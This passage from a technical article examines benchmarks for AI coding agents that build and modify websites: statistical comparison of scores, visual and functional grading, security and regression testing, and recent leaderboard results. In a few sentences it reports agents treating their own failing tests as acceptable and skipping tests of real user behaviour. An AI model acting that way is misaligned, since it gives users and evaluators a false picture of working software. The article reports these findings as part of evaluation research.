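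You et al. leave out games for which grading failed, for example because of a fault in the evaluator's infrastructure. This is fair to the coding agents, but the number of missing games can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 has 7 missing games, and its usable rate would be 72.1% if they were all unusable. Claude Opus 4.6, in second place with 73.0%, has 11 missing games and would reach 75.7% if they were all usable. The missing games could therefore change the order of the top two.

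### When a lead is larger than chance

In the original Vibe Code Bench study, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8% ± 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.6% ± 4.4 on the 50 private apps. The numbers after the ± are standard errors, which here estimate how much a score would typically vary with 50 other apps of the same kind. Tran and colleagues calculate them as

SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores for individual apps and *n* is the number of apps. For GPT-5.3-Codex, *s* is about 33 percentage points, because many of its apps passed nearly everything or almost nothing.

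A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured average covers the true average roughly 95% of the time. This gives 52% to 71% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 49% to 66% for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranges overlap a great deal, but to judge whether one model is better, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between the two averages.

If the models had built different apps, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(4.71² + 4.37²) = 6.4 points. The 4.2-point lead would then have a 95% range from about −8 to +17, so either model could be better.

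But both models built the same apps, so the evaluator can compare them app by app. Here is an invented example with four apps:

| App | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit tracker | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Parking | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Procurement | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| Online shop | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Average | 55% | 50% | 5 |

Each model's average score has a standard error of almost 16 points because the apps differ so much in difficulty. But the difference between the models' scores is nearly the same on every app, so the average difference has a standard error of only 0.4 points. Model A's lead is therefore clear only when the scores are paired by app.

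For the two real models, the paired standard error depends on *r*, the correlation between their scores on the same apps:

√(4.71² + 4.37² − 2 × *r* × 4.71 × 4.37).

If *r* is 0.5, the result is 4.5 points, still larger than the 4.2-point lead. Establishing a lead of that size would then take about 225 apps. With the current number of apps, *r* would have to be about 0.9. That would be very high, since even two builds of the same app by the same model can get quite different scores. The lead also varied by type of app, with GPT-5.3-Codex 7.7 points ahead on apps that needed no outside services but 12 points behind on the seven that needed both payments and email.

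Chen and colleagues compared their two trained models site by site on the 101 *WebGen-Bench* sites. They used the bootstrap, in which a program draws 101 sites at random from the original 101, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the average difference between the models, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The measured difference was 5.7 points, and the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ran from 1.9 to 9.5, so the better model's lead is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of sites. The calculation doesn't account for luck in training or mistakes that the grader makes consistently.

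When each site either passes or fails, the evaluator can compare two models with McNemar's test, which considers only the sites where their results differ. On Chen and colleagues' other benchmark, both models passed 145 of the 250 tasks and both failed 49. The better model alone passed 43 of the remaining 56, and the other alone passed 13. If the models were equally good, these 56 tasks should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

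## Judging appearance, code quality and security

A parking app can pass a complete click-through test and still be unfit for use. The booking page may be too crowded to read, or the code too tangled to change. One driver may be able to cancel another's reservation, or the site may confirm a reservation without storing it. A tester can catch some of these faults with one extra action, but others need a separate evaluation.

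| Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The reservation exists only in the open page | Reloading the page |
| The reservation exists only in the driver's browser | A second account in another browser, where the space still appears free |
| The reservation is in the server's memory but not in the database | Restarting the server |
| Drivers can see each other's reservations | A second account |
| Other drivers have no "Cancel" button, but the server accepts their cancellations | A direct request to the server from a second account |
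| Two drivers can book the last space at the same moment | Two simultaneous requests |
| The page is crowded or ugly | A screenshot and someone to judge it |
| The code is hard to change | Reading, analyzing or changing the code |

A direct request bypasses the page's buttons. To write one, the tester cancels a reservation in the browser as the first driver and records the request that the page sends. The first driver then makes another reservation, say number 18, and the second driver tries to cancel it:

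```js
await secondDriver.request.delete("/api/reservations/18");

await firstDriver.reload();
await expect(firstDriver.getByText("Reservation 18")).toBeVisible();
```

The test checks the reservation itself because some servers report success when they have changed nothing. Afterward, the tester should send the same request from the first driver's account. If that also fails, the request was probably wrong, and the second driver's failure doesn't show that the site protects the reservation.

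### Comparing a page with a design

If the agent received a design, the evaluator can check how closely the site matches it. In Vision2Web, He and colleagues give a judging model the design image and a screenshot of the finished page. The model scores each block of the page, such as the header or a product list, according to a rubric. The average over the blocks is the page's score, and the average over all pages is the visual score. These are some of the results in OpenHands, out of 100:

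| Model | Static pages, desktop | Static pages, mobile | Interactive frontends | Full-stack sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.3 | 48.3 | 29.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 49.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 | 18.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro is best at copying a single page but falls far behind Claude Opus 4.5 on full-stack sites. Some of Gemini's full-stack sites didn't start, but GPT-5's score still fell steeply even though all of its sites did. He et al. found that agents usually reproduce the homepage reasonably well, but later pages have missing components and broken links. The visual score of a large site therefore also depends on whether the agent finished it.

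The judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which could have favored its own pages. In a later check with newer builders, four judging models rescored pages from 153 projects. Their scores differed, but they all ranked the builders in the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own sites last. On 100 designs, the original judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's rankings, compared with 0.78 between people. The judge is therefore reliable enough to compare models over many pages, but not to draw much from a small difference on one page.

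Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, link appearance and function more closely. Agents build ten web applications and eight Android apps from designs made in Figma, a design program. People marked 8,487 interactive components in the designs and recorded where each one belongs and what it should do. For the web applications, a Playwright program looks for each component in the finished site, gives it a placement score between 0 and 1, then operates it and gives it a behavior score. The joint score is the average of

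placement × behavior

over all the components that count. Suppose a page has a perfectly placed button that does nothing and a working search field with a placement score of 0.5. Average placement is 0.75 and average behavior is 0.5, but the joint score is only (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 0.25.

| System | Placement | Behavior | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 in Cursor | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 |
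| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.460 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first of the 14 systems on placement in the web applications, but tenth on behavior and seventh on the joint score. Thirteen of the systems score lower on behavior than on placement.

Guo and colleagues also report that 90.1% of the web builds they audited had at least one control that didn't respond. The rate could be this high even if few controls fail, because the web applications have more than 300 marked components on average. If an application had 230 controls and each had an independent 1% chance of not responding, about 90% of builds would have at least one that didn't respond. The behavior scores are better evidence that the problem is common.

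The placement score measures the position and type of each component, but not whether the colors and fonts match. An agent can score well without looking at the design, because it also receives a file with each component's position and size. In 44.5% of the recorded builds, the agent never opened the screenshots. Vision2Web's judge would be more likely to notice wrong colors.

### Pages that look right but don't work

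*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much appearance and behavior can differ. Its benchmark, WebIGBench, uses 103 pages from popular websites. People designed a task for each page, such as typing a search, pressing a key and clicking a result. A browser agent carried out the tasks' 871 actions on the original pages and took a screenshot after each action.

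The model receives these screenshots and must write a single HTML file that looks and behaves like the original. In one version of the test, it also receives a list of the actions. The browser agent then attempts the same task on the copy. Another model matches the agent's actions to the original ones, and a program compares the screenshots from matched actions. The table shows the results for the three proprietary models, with the number of successful pages calculated from the published rates.

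| Model | Actions listed | Visual similarity | Pages on which the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.78 | 54 of 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.79 | 72 of 103 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.71 | 32 of 103 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.70 | 62 of 103 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.73 | 24 of 103 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.72 | 49 of 103 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize the gap between similarities above 0.7 and much lower success rates, but the two numbers use different scales, and a similarity of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of a page is right. The comparison between the two versions of the test is more convincing. With the list of actions, GPT-5's successes almost doubled while its visual similarity stayed about the same, so an evaluator who looked only at similarity would have missed the improvement.

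This similarity covers only matched actions, so it leaves out screens that the copy never reached. When the program compares all the screenshots in their original order, GPT-5's similarity is only 0.40 without the list and 0.54 with it.

The similarity measure is also a weak guide to appearance. It comes from CLIP, a model that represents an image's general content as a list of numbers. On the pages generated for VISTA, CLIP similarity barely correlated (0.04) with people's ratings of how faithful the pages were, while VISTA's placement score had a correlation of 0.66.

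The models in WebIGBench date from 2025 and couldn't test their pages, so current agents would probably succeed more often. Rankings in more recent work still depend on what is measured. On 45 applications in *UI2App* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best visual fidelity in each of three rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it on interaction by an average of 28 points.

### Judging appearance without a design

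Most customers don't supply a design, so there is no single correct appearance. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) had experts compare sites in pairs and choose the better one. Ten app-building tools each made one site for each of 30 requests, and the experts made more than 4,000 comparisons. A statistical model based on TrueSkill, a method for rating players from their match results, turned these choices into a ranking. Experts can often say which of two pages looks better even if they don't agree on what score a page deserves. But each new tool needs more comparisons, and the ranking doesn't show the tool's developers what to fix.

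Replacing the experts with a model would be cheaper, but *WebDevJudge* (Li et al.) found a significant gap between model judges and human experts in judging web development quality. For example, the models had trouble recognizing that two different implementations did the same thing.

*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,572 real user requests and divides quality into 24 measures, some assessed by fixed rules and others by judging models. Six measures cover general visual quality, including whether the icons have a consistent style, the layout is too sparse and the page is harmonious. Another compares the site with any visual preferences in the request. For a timer app, the checklist includes a minimalist design and a specific tomato red as the primary color. The other measures cover code, content, speed, accessibility, maintainability, and whether the site has the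 requested functions and content.

To set weights for combining the measures, Liu, Fu and colleagues surveyed people at the company that supplied the requests. Participants ranked nine groups of measures by importance, then the measures within each group. The researchers counted only the 141 of 899 responses that took more than two minutes. The weights reflect what people say is important. To find out whether the weights also predict which sites people prefer, an evaluator would have to show the participants pairs of finished sites, as in UI-Bench.

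WebCoderBench never operates the sites. Even to check whether a site has the requested functions, it uses a model that reads the code. Liu, Zou and colleagues point out that this model may count functions that users can't reach.

### Testing and auditing the code

Visual quality isn't a reliable sign of good code. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) had six models build 29 multi-screen mobile apps as web pages and found no correlation between how maintainable the code was and how faithfully the apps matched their designs.

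In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) examined both the code and the running application for web apps built with agentic IDEs, which are code editors with a built-in agent that can change files and run commands. They used GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf to build a note manager, a login module, a file-hosting app, a live chat and a system for background tasks. Each tool built each app three times, and three more builds of the note manager with a newer model brought the total to 48.

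Each build went through the same checks:

1. Install and start the application.
2. Try the required functions by hand in the browser. These are the acceptance tests.
3. Send direct requests to the server with a script and check the responses, the error handling and the effect on stored data.
4. Create or change data, restart the application and check that the data is still there.
5. Run the automated tests that the agent wrote for its own code.
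6. Check the folder structure.

If a check failed, the agent received a description of the problem and tried again. All the builds eventually passed, after an average of 1.1 to 1.7 corrections, depending on the tool. The table shows the number of errors during each tool's 15 builds with the original setup, calculated from the published averages.

| Area | Copilot | Cursor | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
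| Server's response to requests | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Frontend | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent's own tests | 11 | 23 | 14 |
| Stored data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Folder structure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 43 | 29 |

Almost half of the errors concern the agents' own tests, which sometimes missed important cases. Some agents treated failing tests as acceptable. Without the row for tests, the totals are 14, 20 and 15, so the tools differ much less in the number of errors in the application the customer would use.

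The testers found no errors in stored data even though they restarted each application, which is encouraging. But the applications were small, and the instructions specified the data fields and server addresses. On Vision2Web's full-stack sites, incomplete database storage was a typical fault even among the stronger agents. Most of the IDE builds used Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the method is more useful today than the error counts.

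After the corrections, Marceca and colleagues audited the code with two standard programs. One of them, Lighthouse, checks web pages for speed, accessibility, good technical practice and visibility to search engines. All three coding tools scored between 90 and 100 on everything except accessibility, where they averaged about 88. Common faults were poor color contrast and missing form labels, so Lighthouse would probably also flag the unlabeled FlowTide form. It didn't lower scores for the similar templates and blue-violet colors that the agents used for unrelated applications, which an evaluator can notice only by comparing several sites.

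The other program, SonarQube, looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It found an average of 1.3 to 3.9 reliability issues and 3.6 to 4.9 maintainability issues per backend. The system for background tasks had the most of both, and Cursor's versions of it averaged almost 12 reliability issues and 14 maintainability issues.

SonarQube found no security issues, but the applications may still be unsafe. Such a tool can recognize a known dangerous command, but it doesn't check rules specific to the application, such as allowing only the driver who made a reservation to cancel it. Code without that rule can look ordinary, so the evaluator still needs to test it by using a second account to send a cancellation request directly.

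### Readiness for real use

*SWE-WebDevBench* (Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi, 2026) evaluates app-building platforms as if they were software agencies. A customer would expect an agency to understand the business, choose a suitable architecture, write reliable code, make later changes and prepare the application for operation. The benchmark's 25 primary and 43 diagnostic measures cover the perspectives of product management, engineering and operations. The tasks are to create or modify either business software with several user roles or applications built around AI.

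The first evaluation covered six platforms in three subject areas. Saxena and colleagues report four main problems:

- The platforms reduced detailed business requirements to oversimplified technical plans.
- Polished pages often had missing or broken backends.
- No platform scored above 60% for engineering quality, and the human work needed to finish the applications varied a lot.
- No platform scored above 65% for security, against a target of 90%. Scores for handling simultaneous use were as low as 6%.

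A single browser agent will rarely find race conditions, because it never competes with another user. In a parking app, for example, it would see a correct confirmation even if a second driver could book the same space at the same moment.

These security results look much worse than SonarQube's clean report, but the two evaluations used different tools, tasks and measures. SWE-WebDevBench also covers only 18 combinations of platform and subject area, too few to establish how common the problems are. Saxena and colleagues describe their findings as specific to this sample and call for larger replications.

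Results for hosted platforms can also become outdated without notice. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) covers Lovable, v0 and Replit, which change continuously and have no public version numbers. It therefore gives the dates when the tools generated the projects and any build identifiers in the code.

### Whether to combine everything into one number

A single score is convenient for a leaderboard, but it requires deciding how much each measure counts. Dou and colleagues report separate visual and functional scores on Vision2Web, along with a simple average of the two, which gives a point for appearance the same weight as a point for function.

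The weighting of visual and functional scores can decide which model ranks higher. On Vision2Web's interactive frontends in OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 32.4 on visuals and 59.0 on function, while GPT-5 scores 23.9 and 61.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher average, but GPT-5 leads if function counts for more than 78% of the total. The functional difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better on visuals is stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 is better on function.

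WebCoderBench bases its weights on a survey of people, but the scoring method limits how strongly they can express a preference. The survey uses a Borda count, so each participant's first choice among the nine groups gets eight points, the second gets seven, and so on down to zero for the last, for a total of 36. Even if everyone had ranked the requested functions first, that group's weight would have been only 8/36, or 22%. Its actual weight is 13.8%. The two groups that concern appearance have a higher combined weight, 18.7%, although code quality, at 12.0%, also includes a general check of correctness.

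The weights also depend on who answered. Product managers gave the requested functions a weight of 17.3%, while data scientists gave them 11.5%. Designers gave general visual quality 20.8%, compared with 9.0% for all participants, but only two designers took part. Operations staff, with 39 participants, had much more influence on the combined weights.

In the published results, GPT-5-High ranks first and GLM-4.5 second, and GPT-5-High stays ahead under each profession's weights. The order is less stable lower down. GPT-5-Codex-High ranks ninth of the 14 systems, mainly because of its maintainability score, which depends on how repetitive the code is and how many comments it has. Without that score, it would rank third. Comments can help the next developer, but counting them is a crude measure of how easy the code is to change. The next section covers more direct tests.

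Averaging also lets a high score in one area offset a serious fault in another. Suppose a site with a broken login scores 20 for function and 95 for appearance, while a plain but mostly working site scores 75 and 35. The first site has the higher average, 57.5 to 55, although its customers can't log in. Multiplying the scores, as VISTA does for each component, would put the second site ahead.

Multiplication doesn't account for unsafe access rules, however. All the buttons may work and be in the right place even if any driver can cancel any reservation. The evaluator should therefore make safe access rules a mandatory criterion. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) uses a similar condition to test agents that add features to existing software. A solution passes its security measure only if it is both secure and functionally correct, because code that does nothing can't have many vulnerabilities.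 If 60 of 100 solutions work and 15 of those are also secure, the result is 15%.

For the parking app, the conditions could be that drivers can log in, reservations are still there after a restart, and nobody can cancel someone else's reservation. For sites that meet these conditions, the evaluator can report function, appearance and code quality separately. A company whose developers will take over the app can then give more weight to code quality, while an owner who plans to replace it after one season may care more about appearance.

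## Evaluating repairs and new features on an existing site

Having an agent change a site's code is the most direct test of whether the code is easy to change. Customers also ask for changes often, and Vaezipoor thinks they are more likely to want a new feature in an existing product than a whole new product.

When agents start from an existing site, the evaluator must also give every agent the same version and retest the features that worked before the change. Developers call a new failure in one of these features a regression, and they call the tests that look for such failures regression tests.

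### A test plan for one repair

Suppose drivers complain that when they cancel a reservation in the parking app, the space still shows as taken. The evaluator saves a copy of the code, along with a small database that contains two drivers, two reservations by the first driver and one free space. The evaluator then runs the same checks before and after the repair:

| Check | Before the repair | After a good repair |
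|---|---|---|
| The first driver cancels a reservation, and the space shows as free after a reload | Fails | Passes |
| The second driver can book that space | Fails | Passes |
| The first driver's other reservation is still there | Passes | Passes |
| A newly booked space shows as taken | Passes | Passes |
| The second driver can't cancel the first driver's reservation | Passes | Passes |
| The confirmation email gives the right arrival time | Fails | Either |

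The first two checks test the repair, and the next three test for regressions. For example, an agent might "repair" the display by showing every space as free, and the check on newly booked spaces would then fail. The email was already wrong before the repair, and nobody asked the agent to fix it, so it shouldn't affect the score. Without the run on the unrepaired site, the evaluator might blame the agent for the error.

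Every check should start from the same saved state, because a check that cancels a reservation changes the data that the next one needs. Replit copies the whole environment so that many tests can run at once without affecting each other, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), ZenML's summary of how Replit evaluates its agent. If a repair changes the database structure, the evaluator should apply it to the old data and check that existing reservations survive.

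Retesting also gives the grader more chances to be wrong, and a wrongly failed check looks like a regression. The evaluator can find many of these errors by rerunning the failed checks on both the old and new versions.

Some old tests have to change along with the site. If the customer decides that drivers may no longer cancel on the day of the reservation, a test that cancels today's reservation should now fail. The evaluator has to update that test before grading, or a correct change will look like a regression.

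### Planted faults and requested changes in WebCompass

WebCompass and VibeSWEBench, the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, both test new builds, edits and repairs separately. For the edits and repairs in WebCompass, Lei and colleagues chose 50 clean websites with 32,000 to 64,000 characters of code each. They kept each site as a single page and also made a multi-page version, giving 100 starting projects.

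Each of the 600 editing tasks involves adding one of 16 kinds of feature, such as a shopping cart, a sortable table or a notification center. The instructions describe what should change but omit implementation details such as the names of elements in the code.

For the 600 repair tasks, a language model plants faults in the clean sites. The 11 types of fault are based on an analysis of more than 200 real projects and bug reports. Seven concern layout, such as overlapping text or poor contrast. Two concern the structure of the HTML, and the other two are disabled controls and missing attributes. For instance, the model could disable FlowTide's "Subscribe" button by adding a line of CSS that makes the browser ignore clicks on it. Lei and colleagues record the exact reverse of every planted change, so they know a repair exists. The agent gets only a vague description of the problem.

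For many layout faults, Lei and colleagues are too strict in describing the recorded repair as the only correct one. If two pieces of text overlap, a developer could move one, shorten a line or enlarge the box, and any of these might satisfy a customer.

The three kinds of task have different graders and different criteria:

| | New site | Edit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An agent uses the site in a browser and runs its own test code | The changed code, error logs, and screenshots before and after | The same as for edits, plus the recorded repair and a screenshot of the correct site |
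| Execution | The site builds and starts | The change applies and is in the right places | The change applies and addresses the cause |
| Function | Features match the specification | New features work and old interactions remain intact | Interactions work |
| Appearance | The design is good | The requested change is visible and the rest is consistent | The page matches the correct screenshot |

The judging model evaluates edits and repairs from screenshots and code, without clicking on anything. It can detect a deleted button in a screenshot, but it has to infer from the code whether a remaining button still works. It can therefore easily miss regressions that appear only after several actions.

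WebCompass has a checklist for each criterion and scores the criterion as the harmonic mean of its items, so one bad item lowers the score sharply. If an edit gets 10, 10 and 0 points out of 10 on three items, the ordinary average is 67%. WebCompass counts the zero as 1 out of 10, so the score is 3 / (1 + 1 + 10) = 25%. An edit that adds a good new feature but breaks an old one can therefore lose most of its points for function.

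The table shows results for five of the ten models. The scores for new sites, edits and repairs are averages of the three criteria, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | New sites | Edits | Repairs | Repairs: addressing the cause | Repairs: interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 48.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.6 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 54.2 | 87.3 |
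| GPT-5.2 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 41.2 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 60.8 | 40.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2 | 25.6 | 47.7 | 27.3 | 68.9 |

Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open-weight model in the study, scores half as high on edits as on new sites. Evaluating only new sites would make it look much closer to the leading models than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 leads on new sites and edits, but Gemini 3 Pro is better at repairs.

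The repair scores look respectable mainly because the interaction scores are high. Nine of the 11 fault types don't affect interactions, so a model can do well on this criterion without repairing much. Addressing the cause was much harder, and no model scored above 55 on it.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and also got the highest overall score, 67.4 against 66.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores it gave correlated closely with human scores on 200 samples (0.93 to 0.96, depending on the task), but even a slight bias toward its own work could account for its 0.7-point lead.

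### New features on sound code and on the agent's own code

In WebCompass, the agent always starts from somebody else's clean code. On a platform such as Replit, it usually has to extend what it built earlier. ViBench covers both cases, along with new applications:

| Setting | Starting point |
|---|---|
| New application | A requirement document and no code |
| "Vibe-to-ref" | A sound reference application |
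| "Vibe-on-Vibe" | The application that the same agent built earlier |

Zhong and colleagues found that agents did better when adding a feature to the reference application than when building a new one. One likely reason is that an agent building a new application has to get everything right, including login and data storage, while the reference application already has these parts. Vaezipoor, however, describes adding a feature as inherently harder than starting from nothing, because the agent first has to understand the existing code.

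The advantage doesn't carry over to the agents' own code. Seven of the nine models did worse there than on the reference application, and the share of complete failures rose sharply. The rise in complete failures is more convincing than the count of seven, which is fairly weak evidence by itself. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, at least seven of nine would do worse about 9% of the time.

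Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding errors. Errors could compound when a new feature depends on an old one that is broken. If the parking app never stores reservations, a monthly report of reservations will be empty, however well the agent builds the report. Errors could also compound when the old features all work but the code is so tangled that the agent makes mistakes when changing it.

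Unnoticed faults could account for a large drop even if tangled code had no effect. Suppose an agent adds a feature successfully to 70% of sound applications, but 30% of its own applications have an unnoticed fault that makes the new feature fail. Its success rate on its own applications would then be 0.7 × 70% = 49%. To measure the effect of tangled code separately, an evaluator could take only the agent's applications that passed every test and compare its success rate on them with its rate on reference versions of the same applications.

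The high scores on ViBench's public leaderboard don't show whether this problem has become smaller. The results from May 2026 cover only new applications.

### Code that becomes longer and more tangled

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to an agent's code as the agent keeps extending it. The 36 problems are command-line programs and programs that answer requests through an API, so the results are only indirect evidence about websites. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, and there are 196 in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. If it wrote the first version for Python alone, it has to rewrite a lot. The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session, with only the files from the previous one.

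Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function has a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, which increases with every "if" or loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and five with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, which weigh 16 each. Its erosion is 200 / 280 = 71%.

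The 15 models averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the GitHub projects' histories. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the GitHub projects. This comparison is less fair, because an agent's step adds a set of features, while a step in a GitHub project may be a small correction.

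It is less clear whether messy code makes the agents fail. Orlanski and colleagues told some agents to avoid a list of bad habits, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%. But it also passed every test at fewer checkpoints, 18 instead of 29. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote cleaner code too, and passed as many checkpoints as before. Cleaner code didn't help these agents within the benchmark, but it may help after more than eight rounds of changes or when a person has to take over.

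At every checkpoint, the tests for the new features run together with all the earlier tests. Without the special instructions, GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but it passed both the new and the earlier tests at only 29. At the other 26, at least one earlier test failed. Not all of these failures are regressions, because a feature that never worked keeps failing its test at every later checkpoint.

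### Features that stop working later

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions directly by tracking whether requirements that have already passed still pass. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks based on 34 software projects. Browser applications are one of seven kinds of software it covers, along with services, libraries and command-line tools, so its overall figures aren't specific to websites.

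One of the browser tasks extends the drawing program Excalidraw. An early request is for a menu that creates connected shapes, and a later one is for connectors that follow a shape when the user drags it. At each stage, the evaluator checks three things:

1. The newly requested behavior works.
2. Everything the user requested earlier still works.
3. The project still passes its baseline tests, which cover what worked before the task began.

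Feng and colleagues have a reference solution for each stage to make sure the stages are compatible. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous reference solution and pass on the new one and all later ones.

They gave 12 models the same tasks in three ways:

| How the agent receives the requirements | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% |
| One request after another | 51.6% |
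| One request after another, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% |

GPT-6 Astra did best with corrections and completed 72.1%. Agents did worst when they had all the requirements from the start, perhaps because they had only one session to implement everything. The corrections helped but also increased the models' token use by 47.2%.

With corrections allowed, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed one check failed a later one. When a stage failed at first, the agent got everything right within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. When it did repair the requirement in question, another requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

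An agent that is good at repairs can still break existing features. Grok 4.6 recovered from the largest share of failed stages but also broke the largest share of working requirements. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of the tasks, but V4 recovered from about twice the share of its failed stages, while V4.1 kept more of its working features intact. V4.1 would be safer for a customer who rarely checks old features, though one who tests every version might prefer V4.

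Feng and colleagues also examined the failed runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent either skipped testing what the user would do or tested only an internal part of the program. In one case, a function for merging data passed the agent's test, but the running program still behaved the old way. On the tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of failures occurred because different parts of the program handled the same data inconsistently. Such faults are probably much harder to repair than most of those in WebCompass, where overlapping text or poor contrast is often visible in a screenshot.

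### Products built through many requests

ViBench 2.0 tests how coding agents handle a long series of changes to a website. Its 17 products imitate widely used software, and the coding agent adds each of the 241 requested features to its own earlier code. A browser agent runs each product's share of the 544 test plans only after the last request for that product.

Catasta evaluated nine models. The strongest produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds, and the open-weight models produced none.

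Over three releases of one model family, the full-pass rate on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. These percentages are consistent with four builds per product, with 1 of 32 builds passing at first and 17 of 32 at the end. They can't come from one build per product, which would give only multiples of 12.5%. An increase this large is very unlikely to be luck, although eight products are a small sample of what customers ask for.

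The change per request is smaller. If each product had 14 equally risky requests and faults were independent, the share of requests the agent handles without leaving a lasting fault would have risen from about 78% to 96%.

Progress on these products may not extend to other software. In *Multi-step SWE*, Lin (2026) tested nine models on general software engineering tasks, using 69 series of 5 to 15 dependent changes, each of them several hours of work. The best model had a solve rate of only 18.5%, and all nine models failed the same 38 tasks.

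### Grading every version or only the last

FeatureLoop and SlopCodeBench grade the software after every change, while ViBench 2.0 grades only the finished product. Grading only at the end takes far fewer test runs. If a product has 14 requests and 32 test plans spread evenly over them, running all the plans that apply after each request would take about 240 runs instead of 32. Grading at the end is also simpler when customers change their minds, because the tests only have to match the final requirements.

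But the final result doesn't show what happened along the way. If the login breaks after the third request and the agent repairs it after the eleventh, the product can still pass. That is fine for a customer who waits until everything is finished, but one who is already using the product would have been locked out until the repair.

FeatureLoop has a second score that gives less credit when the agent needs more responses to get each stage right, and none for a stage it never completes. On this score, the average falls from 64.1% to 39.2%. Four models each complete 70.5% of the tasks, but their second scores range from 40.8% to 45.4%, so some need more responses than others to reach the same completion rate.

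Unless the benchmark is meant to test how agents respond to feedback, the evaluator should keep the intermediate results hidden from them.

A compromise that needs fewer runs is to run each test plan twice, once when the agent adds the feature and again at the end, which takes 64 runs in the example. This separates features that never worked from those that broke later, but it misses features that broke and recovered in between.

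If the evaluator also saves the code and database after each request, they can find out which request caused a regression. They test a version halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail, then repeat this with the half that contains the change. With 14 versions, this takes at most four more runs per broken feature. The method works only if the feature broke once and stayed broken, and if the grader is reliable, because one wrong verdict can send the search to the wrong half.

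## What the results show about agents

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vibe Code Bench with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. In the original study by Tran and colleagues from early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest with 61.8%. The 21.7-point difference doesn't measure how much agents have improved, because Vals AI changed the grader in between.

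The real improvement is probably larger. All scores fell when Vals AI regraded existing builds in November, so Claude Fable 5.2 would presumably have scored above 83.5% under the old rules. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), an experiment from October, gives a rough idea of how much higher. There, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.8% at its highest effort setting, compared with 78.5% on the December leaderboard, and GPT-6 Sol scored 89.0%, compared with 71.6%. Grading can't explain all of the difference, since the costs per app show that the builds were different too. Still, a rise from about 60% to about 90% under the old rules probably describes the year better than a rise from 62% to 84%.

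The ranking of the top models is uncertain. When Vals AI compared pairs of setups on the same 50 apps in October, the 95% ranges extended about 3 to 5 points on either side of the measured difference. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by only 2.6 points, and the top 16 models are within 8.5 points of one another.

### What a build costs

Each model in this table has the best score on the December leaderboard among models that cost the same or less.

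| Model | Score | Cost per app | Time per app |
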